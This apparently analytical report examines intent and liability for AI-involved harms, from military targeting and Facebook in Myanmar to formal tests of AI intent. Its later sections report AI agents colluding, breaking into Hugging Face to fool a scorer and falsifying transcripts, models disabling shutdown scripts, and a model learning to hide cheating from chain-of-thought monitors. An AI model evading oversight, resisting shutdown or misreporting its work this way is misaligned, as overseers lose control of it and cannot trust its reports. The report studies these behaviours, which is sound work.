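Because this knowledge was scattered, recklessness is hard to prove against any one person. The analyst seems to have known the most about the building but did not choose targets. The people who chose them may have known only what was in the database. Some American courts let prosecutors combine what a company's employees know when the company is the defendant. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. But prosecutors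 cannot use this method to convict an individual, and combined knowledge does not show that anyone decided to disregard it.

Only the US military can supply most of the information missing from the table. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom. A preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to a targeting mistake based on outdated DIA data, and on 19 May Centcom's commander said investigators had "correlated" it with an American missile. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) described one attempt to make Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth release the findings. Officials say the full report has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it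 until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

### Facebook in Myanmar: a different aim

Facebook both developed and deployed the software that ordered posts in its users' feeds. The software ranked posts higher when it predicted that a user was more likely to like, comment on or share them. This suited Facebook, which earned money from advertising, but it also suited people who wanted to spread hatred of the Rohingya, because shocking rumours attract comments and shares.

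In 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called Facebook a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate and noted that, for most of the country's users, Facebook was the internet. The mission described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". It did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent examination of that question. Facebook had commissioned a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to review its effect on human rights in Myanmar. In November 2018 the consultancy also reported that people had used the platform to incite violence offline, but it said that the relationship between posts and harm was not fully understood. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough.

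By then the company had been receiving warnings for about five years. Steve Stecklow's Reuters investigation *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes several. Aela Callan, a journalist and researcher, raised the problem with a senior executive in November 2013. In July 2014, a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at the company's headquarters that Facebook risked playing the role radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Early that year, the company had two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts for a country with millions of users.

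No public evidence, including the warnings, shows that anyone at Facebook wanted Rohingya people to die. The army officers who ran anti-Rohingya pages had a hostile purpose, but Facebook's purpose was growth, and its software promoted popular posts regardless of their content. Classifying the company's part by its aim would therefore group it with ordinary advertising businesses.

Facebook's awareness of the risk is a better basis for blame. After Madden's presentation, at least some employees knew that people who followed Myanmar closely feared mass violence. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show that particular decision-makers understood the risk and disregarded it. The company's lawyers could point to its existing rules against hate speech and the reviewers it later hired, and a weak response to a warning is harder to classify than no response. Amnesty International's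 *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's parent company, Meta, "knew or should have known" that its algorithms were amplifying harmful content. That phrase covers both knowledge and negligence, and the evidence may not support a more specific finding.

The difficulty remains under the law on helping others to commit crimes. The Rome Statute requires someone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The UN tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia required only that the person knew their conduct would assist the crime. An executive who merely suspected that the ranking software might help killers would probably meet neither test.

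### Lavender: accepted risk

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the system learned the characteristics of known militants and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army authorised its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had identified the person's affiliation correctly about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

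Abraham's sources also said that, in the first weeks, the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers assess each strike separately and do not attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said they were lawful. This supports part of Abraham's account, but nobody outside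 the military has been able to check the error rate or how officers used the scores.

If the account is right, the officers took two kinds of risk, and the law treats them differently. The first was that the target might not be a militant. Taken at face value, a 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names means that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not everyone marked was attacked. The second was that civilians near a real militant would die. An officer may foresee those deaths with near certainty and still act lawfully if they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage he expects, so his knowledge that civilians will die does not settle whether he committed a crime.

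When some targets are misidentified, it is hard to say whether the person who approved the strikes knew that the wrong people would be killed. Suppose that an officer approves 100 strikes on targets chosen with 90 per cent accuracy. He can honestly say that each target is probably a militant, but he can also be practically certain that some of the 100 are not. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge seems to apply to the series but not to any one strike. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons argues that foreseeing harm across a large activity is usually less blameworthy than foreseeing it from a single act. For example, a builder who puts up many skyscrapers can expect a worker to die eventually, but he is not considered a murderer. The comparison is weaker for the officer's strikes, because the builder is not trying to kill anyone and because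 good safety rules reduce the number of deaths, unlike the reported 20-second check.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named a related problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some degree. A machine that keeps learning after it is put into use may act on rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could foresee. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

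Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make its own choices, and the commander who sent it could not control those choices. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each such death, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

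One reply is that somebody still chose to use an unpredictable machine. A zookeeper who lets a tiger into a playground cannot predict which child it will attack, but he is responsible for letting it in. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ordinary practices of holding people to account are flexible enough for such cases. This reply works well for recklessness and negligence, since a person can be at fault for taking a risk. It does less to establish specific intent, because releasing the tiger does not show that the zookeeper wanted a particular child dead.

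The three episodes fit Matthias's theory only loosely, because none depended on a machine behaving in a way its users could not have foreseen. The Minab record was out of date before anyone fed it into Maven. Facebook's software promoted the kind of post it was built to promote, and the army had reportedly measured Lavender's error rate. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described an older difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a result that no one person seems responsible. AI adds to that problem by increasing the number of decisions and reducing the time people spend on each. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that AI also makes it harder to trace who had access to what information and who ignored it.

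Organisations under pressure to name someone may choose the person nearest to the machine. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The Uber crash of 2018 is a partial example, because the safety driver had been looking at her phone and deserved some blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But she had not designed the system, which depended on one bored person staying alert. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

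A targeting officer at Minab, or an analyst with 20 seconds for each name, could end up in the same position. The blame would then fall on someone with little power over the rules, staffing or pace of the work, and investigators would still not know what the people who decided those things intended.

### Does recklessness make a war crime?

American leaders have denied that anyone meant to hit the Minab school. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked it on purpose. These denials matter only if the crime requires purpose or something close to it, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

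The Rome Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or civilian objects. Just Security argues that a mistake caused by a stale database falls well short of this if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school. On that view, even gross negligence would not be enough. ICC judges have disagreed about Article 30, the statute's general rule on intent. In 2007, a chamber in the *Lubanga* case thought it could cover someone who foresees a risk and accepts it. Another chamber rejected that reading in the *Bemba* case two years later, and the stricter view has since prevailed.

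Other parts of the law are less strict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) treats "wilfully" attacking civilians as a grave breach. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. Bo examined this question for autonomous weapons in a 2021 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. Someone who deploys such a weapon typically risks civilians' lives without targeting them, so a definition limited to intent and knowledge leaves much of that conduct unpunished. Including recklessness would narrow the gap without requiring anyone to prove what the weapon would do in advance.

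The case for a stricter standard is that war forces people to act on poor information. Almost every commander knows that some targets on a long list may be wrong, and if that general awareness were enough to convict, an honest error could become a war crime. Criminal defendants are also entitled to rely on the words of a statute, and "intentionally" does not ordinarily mean "recklessly". The case for including recklessness seems stronger where the risk was specific and a check was easy, as with a school that had painted walls and its own website, than it does for a truck glimpsed at night.

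The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran used the lower standard, recklessness. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. It concluded that the US acted recklessly because it was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the finding presumably relies on customary law, the unwritten binding rules that arise from states' general practice. The finding can therefore be consistent with Just Security's view of the statute. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*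 notes.

### When failure to check is evidence

Investigators cannot observe intent directly, but they can examine what people did to avoid a mistake. Bo argues in the Asser Institute interview that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. At Minab, she says, the failure was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that those involved either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

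She may be right about the risk, but the public evidence is weaker than her claim. An officer who looked at a recent image would have seen the painted walls, but if he never looked, the walls are not evidence of what he believed. He could have failed to look because of indifference, overwork or misplaced trust in Maven, and only indifference clearly suggests recklessness.

Evidence that people knew the records were unreliable would help separate these explanations. Woodcock and Dorsey write that using data known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard rather than a genuine accident. If the former DIA analyst's testimony is accurate, senior officials knew that target files in general had become outdated. A court would still have to decide whether they knew enough about the danger to civilians, and whether the people who approved the strike knew it too. The Model Penal Code goes further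 and treats someone who avoids learning a fact as knowing it if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. A planner who suspected that the building was a school and chose not to check would meet this test, but one who trusted the label would not.

The assessment could change depending on what the planners knew and how far apart the missiles hit. According to The Straits Times, the UN mission said that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described an old facility on a target list. If planners had fresh information about a person there, it is harder to explain why they had none about the children. Just Security describes three hits in rapid succession, while a photo caption published by Fox News puts two strikes about 40 minutes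 apart. With a gap that long, someone might have seen the result of the first strike before ordering the next. If the missiles were already on their way, or nobody was watching, little can be inferred about intent from the later hits.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge for individual members of the US military. Article 92 of the US military code requires proof that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Prosecutors would not need to show that the service member meant to hit a school. But the charge would be for failing to do a job, not for the deaths of more than 150 people. The same was true of the Koebel brothers' guilty pleas to common nuisance in the Walkerton case.

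### State responsibility without a guilty person

A state can be responsible for a breach of international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The UN International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require only that conduct be attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations. Fault matters if the obligation itself requires it, as the prohibition of genocide does. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the US is a party, a state is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces.

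The duty to verify targets is especially important at Minab because investigators can find a breach without identifying the person who should have noticed the school. Customary law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that it will not hit civilians. Investigators can compare the checks that staff carried out with the images and time they had before the strike. Just Security treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the hit on a civilian building. The US could respond that it believed reasonably and in good faith that the target was lawful, but whether that belief was reasonable depends mainly on the same checks.

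Compensation is possible without agreement about fault. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* misinterpreted information from its computerised combat system and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the US agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

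The families from Minab may find it harder to reach a court that can hold the US responsible. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iranian media, reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that Iran has begun proceedings in the US and four European countries and is considering going to the ICC. European courts generally cannot hear claims against another state over its armed forces' actions in war, and American law bars most damages claims arising from combat. The ICC tries individuals. Neither Iran nor the US is a member, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto, referred the case.

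State responsibility is even less useful in Facebook's case, because a private company's conduct does not normally count as that of its home state. Civil claims against the company may require proof only of negligence, but lawyers would still have to show that its ranking of posts, and not only the posts themselves, contributed to particular injuries.

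## Can an AI system have intent, and what would show it?

An AI system may pursue a goal that leads to harm even if nobody who built or used it intended that harm. Whether this counts as intent on the system's part depends on the definition. If intent requires consciousness, or a mind that deserves punishment, no accepted method can show that an AI system has it. Some computer scientists use a narrower definition, in which a system intends an outcome if bringing it about was a reason the system acted as it did. Intent in this sense can be tested, at least in principle.

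### The counterfactual test

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as having intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) put a similar idea into mathematical form.

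Let *a* be the act the agent chose, *a′* an alternative, and *O* the outcome in question. EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*, meaning how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. EU(*a′*; *O* = *Oₐ*) is the expected utility of the alternative if *O* is fixed at the value it would have had under *a*. In the simplest case, the agent intended *O* if two conditions hold:

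1. EU(*a*) > EU(*a′*) for every alternative under comparison.
2. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*; *O* = *Oₐ*) for at least one alternative.

The first condition means that the agent had a reason to choose *a*. The second means that the reason disappears once *O* is guaranteed.

Suppose that the AI agent at the water plant values the savings from a lower chlorine dose at 10 and is indifferent to whether anyone dies.

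| Guaranteed outcome | Value of lowering the dose | Value of keeping the dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | The agent lowers the dose |
| The savings | 10 | 10 | It has no reason left to lower the dose, so it intended the savings |
| The deaths | 10 | 0 | It still lowers the dose, so it did not intend the deaths |

A malicious agent might value the savings at 6 and the deaths at 6. Guaranteeing only one of them would not change its choice, because lowering the dose would still be worth 12 and keeping it only 6. Under a naive version of the test, the agent would therefore have intended neither. Both sets of definitions avoid this by counting as intended every outcome in the smallest group that, if guaranteed together, would remove the reason for the act.

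The test also covers outcomes that an agent seeks only as a means to its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If it were certain to stay on anyway, it would not need to resist, so it intends to stay on even though its final goal is only to deliver the coffee. English law treats people similarly. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his larger purpose.

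Ward and colleagues also corrected a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result. An algorithm rewarded for keeping people watching videos does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make that happen. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the viewing time it gets from sleeping users but not the time it gets by showing addictive videos. The newer definition reverses this, because it holds that an agent can intend only what it believes its choice can affect.

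### Side effects

The water-plant agent did not intend the deaths under this test, even if it was certain they would happen. The same is true of a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money and does not care whether the passengers die. But an English jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Under the Model Penal Code, he killed knowingly.

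Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm as a side effect more often than as an aim, because a system that concentrates on one objective may ignore everything else. His companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds a definition of intent for side effects that does not require knowing what the agent values. In the water plant case, an investigator would mainly need to know whether the agent foresaw the deaths as practically certain.

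That question is easier, but it may have no answer, because some systems learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward without ever predicting what those actions will do. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and he notes that people can inspect an algorithm. But a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and researchers can so far interpret only some of them as anything like a belief.

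### What an investigator would need

To apply the formal test, an investigator must know what the agent believed, what it valued and which alternatives to compare. The choice of alternatives can change which results count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

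A finding of intent also depends on how the investigator describes the events. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If it treats them as a single event, the bystander intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that intention is "very much model dependent". This is a serious weakness in a homicide investigation, because opposing experts could agree on every fact and still reach opposite findings.

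Ward and colleagues offer a second version of the test, based only on behaviour. The investigator changes the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed and watches whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues apply this test to experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Researchers had trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it still continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A system trained with coins in many places changed course.

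The method gave a stranger result with GPT-4, a language model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user already had that knowledge. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence also changed something else. It may have made it clearer that the text was about explosives, or given more weight to the model's training against causing harm.

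Even a clean result shows only that a system adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome. A thermostat does this in a simple way, since it stops heating a room that something else has warmed. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more suitable the more a system behaves like a rational agent. The test therefore shows what a system was working towards, but not whether it deserves blame.

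### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No injuries have been reported, so this was an AI incident and not a mass-harm episode, but it left unusually detailed evidence of motive. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. An automated scorer marks each attempt. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag.

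Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, with its permission, examining what had happened. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

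The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing the answers to the agents' tasks. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer, or "flag", for any task, yet they kept going. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

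Other evidence supports this reading. Before the attack, most of the agents' shared work was on ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that work. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about falsifying their transcripts always wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after a search found no link to the programs it had to exploit. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

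The agents' access to the answers created an accidental version of the counterfactual test. They could get the answers without attacking Hugging Face but attacked anyway, so the answers alone cannot have been their reason. They believed they still lacked a way to get a passing score. In fact, OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Their mistake does not count against the finding, because the test depends on what an agent believes.

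It also does not make the break-in accidental. The agents would have had no reason to break in if they had already had the records they wanted, so the break-in was an intended means, like the coffee robot's resistance to being switched off. Nor did they misunderstand their instructions, which allowed only the specified flaw. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one refused and described the activity as malicious, according to a paraphrase of its reasoning in the LessWrong copy of the report.

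It is harder to say whose intent this was. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so a wish to raise their own scores cannot explain everything they did. The definition in Ward and colleagues' paper covers one agent making one decision and includes no rule for combining the aims of 700 agents that joined at different times and for different reasons.

The investigators did not apply the formal test, and much of what it requires was unavailable to them.

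| The test requires | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The agents' beliefs | Written reasoning, with small gaps in most transcripts |
| What the agents valued | Inferences from reasoning and messages; how training had shaped the behaviour was outside the agreed scope |
| The alternatives to compare | Some agents' reasoning about whether to join, continue or submit |
| A rerun with one outcome guaranteed | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |

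In a simple rerun, OpenAI could have told fresh copies of the model that the scorer would accept any correct flag, and then watched whether they still looked for Hugging Face's data. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, so tests on another would have been a poor substitute.

The transcripts were also too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. These analysing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the attacker they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the analysing agents had lied. The conclusion about the scorer is still fairly convincing, because the attackers' possession of the flags and the subjects of their messages both support it. Claims about what a particular attacker wanted are less certain.

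### Reading motives from behaviour

In the 1970s, researchers taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported that some could form sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded in 1979 that he had mostly been responding to prompts from his teachers. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see a similar danger in research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that people did not want it to have. They warn that researchers may attribute human traits to a system too readily, rely on striking anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

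The Hugging Face inquiry avoids part of this criticism because it counted behaviour across more than a thousand transcripts instead of relying on a few quotations. But analysis agents chose many of its examples, and phrases such as "inclination to help their peers" describe a pattern in human terms without explaining it. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings. What looks like loyalty may therefore have been a habit from training.

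In an earlier dispute, two teams inferred different motives from the same behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Some models disabled the script. In early tests OpenAI's o3 did so in seven of 100 runs, even though the instructions said to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as evidence of a drive to survive.

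In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed that a survival drive explained why models resisted shutdown. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and it was unclear which instruction came first. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3. This suggests that the models had been trying to complete the task, since clarifying the instructions should not remove a survival drive. But the resistance could also disappear if the models had such a drive and a stronger motive to obey.

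Palisade later tested more models and wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models kept interfering with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to, so ambiguous instructions cannot explain every case. The rate of interference also depended on whether the prompt mentioned the model's own survival. That is compatible with both a survival drive and imitation of the many stories in which a machine fights to stay on.

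A more direct experiment, based on the counterfactual test, would be to guarantee that the maths problems will be finished and then threaten the shutdown. A model that only wanted to complete its task would have no reason to resist. Both sides can agree that the models disabled the script deliberately, as a means to some further aim, but they disagree about what that aim was. The aim matters for predicting what a model will do elsewhere. It matters less for deciding whether the interference was intended, because the counterfactual test and English law both treat means as intended.

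Since the Hugging Face intrusion, METR has set out what a fuller diagnosis would involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in different circumstances. They should then look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. A complete investigation could take weeks or months and would need access that only the developer can give. A company whose system had killed people would therefore control much of the evidence of the system's motives.

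### How far to trust written reasoning

Most of the evidence about motives in these cases comes from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text can be revealing, but it is an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

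*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. A chain of thought that mentions no harmful plan is therefore weak evidence that the model had none, particularly if the developer has trained the model on what its reasoning should look like.

An incriminating chain of thought is better evidence, especially when it fits what the system then did. Complicated tasks also make concealment harder, because a model that needs to plan in writing will find it difficult to leave the plan out. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating. They tried to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful small-scale fakes, but they showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. The investigators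 were unsure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had never learned that they might be penalised for what they wrote there.

The evidence is therefore best when a model does not adapt its reasoning to an audience, and that may not last. One investigator, in a post archived by The Code, thought the team had reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, such as whether the agents knew that people did not want what they were doing. The investigator also predicted that such investigations will become harder.

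### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving a person's job to a machine. Ayres and Balkin would treat AI systems as agents that create risks on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them, and would judge those people by objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. Courts would then not have to decide whether an AI system had intent.

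Courts already use several standards that don't require proof of what a defendant actually intended. They can ask whether a company took reasonable care, or hold it strictly liable, which means it pays for the harm even if it was careful. They can also presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Ayres and Balkin point out that some intent requirements exist to protect human freedom. Defamation law, for example, makes it hard for public figures to sue so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs, but software has no such fear.

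Under this approach, a court considering the Hugging Face intrusion could ask whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate without deciding what any agent intended. Agents had gained unauthorised control of an internal system in late June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability and wiped the messages the agents had left for one another. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Whether the precautions were adequate would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before the restart and what other safeguards were available.

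The proposal is less suited to deciding how grave a wrong was, because a presumption that is fair when a court is awarding compensation may be unfair when it is deciding whether someone is a murderer. After *DPP v Smith* in 1961, English law briefly applied an objective test of intention in murder cases, which treated a result as intended if it was the natural consequence of an act. Ashton notes that the law soon abandoned the test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

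### When the people were careful

Suppose the operator of the water plant did everything a court could reasonably ask. She hired independent testers, set a minimum chlorine dose and had an engineer check the readings every day. The developer had also tested the agent thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The agent still found a way to lower the dose while reporting normal readings, and 60 people died.

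Under a standard of reasonable care, neither the operator nor the developer is liable. A presumption about foreseeable consequences does not help if nobody could have foreseen these deaths. Even the English offence of supplying unfit water allows a defence of due diligence. Strict liability would compensate the families, but it would apply equally if a sound valve had failed without warning. The deaths would be classed with ordinary accidents, although a system had hidden the danger from the people who could have stopped it.

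Ayres and Balkin could reply that such cases will be rare, because what counts as reasonable care changes with experience. The Hugging Face agents falsified some of their own records, and the report about them is public, so an operator who now relies on readings that an AI agent can alter may be careless even if her precautions would have seemed ample a few years ago. Some such cases will still occur, because the first failure of any new kind will surprise even careful people.

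*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers a rival proposal that would let courts distinguish the agent from the valve. It sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. A court might then find that the agent had deliberately concealed the low dose. But that finding would require the same evidence of motive that Ayres and Balkin hope to avoid needing. It would also leave open how to treat the careful operator, who would be held responsible for an intention she neither shared nor knew about.

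Both proposals need a person or company to hold to account. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years legal systems that gave rights to corporations, temples or rivers acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. She warns that an AI agent may sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. If an untraceable user had released the water-plant agent, a court could apply either standard and still have no operator to judge.

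## Which frameworks sort AI catastrophes by intent?

Researchers who classify AI catastrophes can consider intent even where a court would have nobody to try. Most of them want to know where the danger comes from and which precautions would help, since a terrorist plot calls for different measures from a faulty product. Their schemes differ in whose intent they count and in how they treat harm that somebody foresaw but did not want. Critics allege this kind of harm in the cases of Minab, Facebook and Lavender.

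### Misuse, accident and structure

The simplest scheme divides AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody wanted. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Lawfare, 2019) that this division focuses attention on the last step before the harm. They added structural causes, meaning the conditions under which people build and use AI, such as competition between companies or armies, and how AI changes those conditions. For example, a faster targeting system may tempt a nervous enemy to strike first, even if the system works as designed and nobody has misused it.

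Someone looking for an accident at Minab would probably stop at the outdated database record. Someone looking for structural causes would also ask why staff were choosing targets in minutes and why one person was doing the civilian-harm work of ten. Both accounts can be true, so the three labels work better as questions to ask about an episode than as categories to sort it into. Intent helps only to separate misuse from accident.

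### What the creators expected

*TASRA*, or "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (Critch and Russell, 2023), sorts risks into six types, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the first. It covers harm to society as a whole, and harm to individuals or groups if it is widespread enough, though it sets no numerical threshold. Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who use branching questions to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. Someone classifying a risk answers up to five questions about the people who created the technology and stops at the first "no".

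| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many companies interact and cause the "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends leave their jobs or studies together |
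| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that it gets better feedback when it makes users nervous, and people come to distrust one another |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that makes its users cause problems for each other, although employees have complained |
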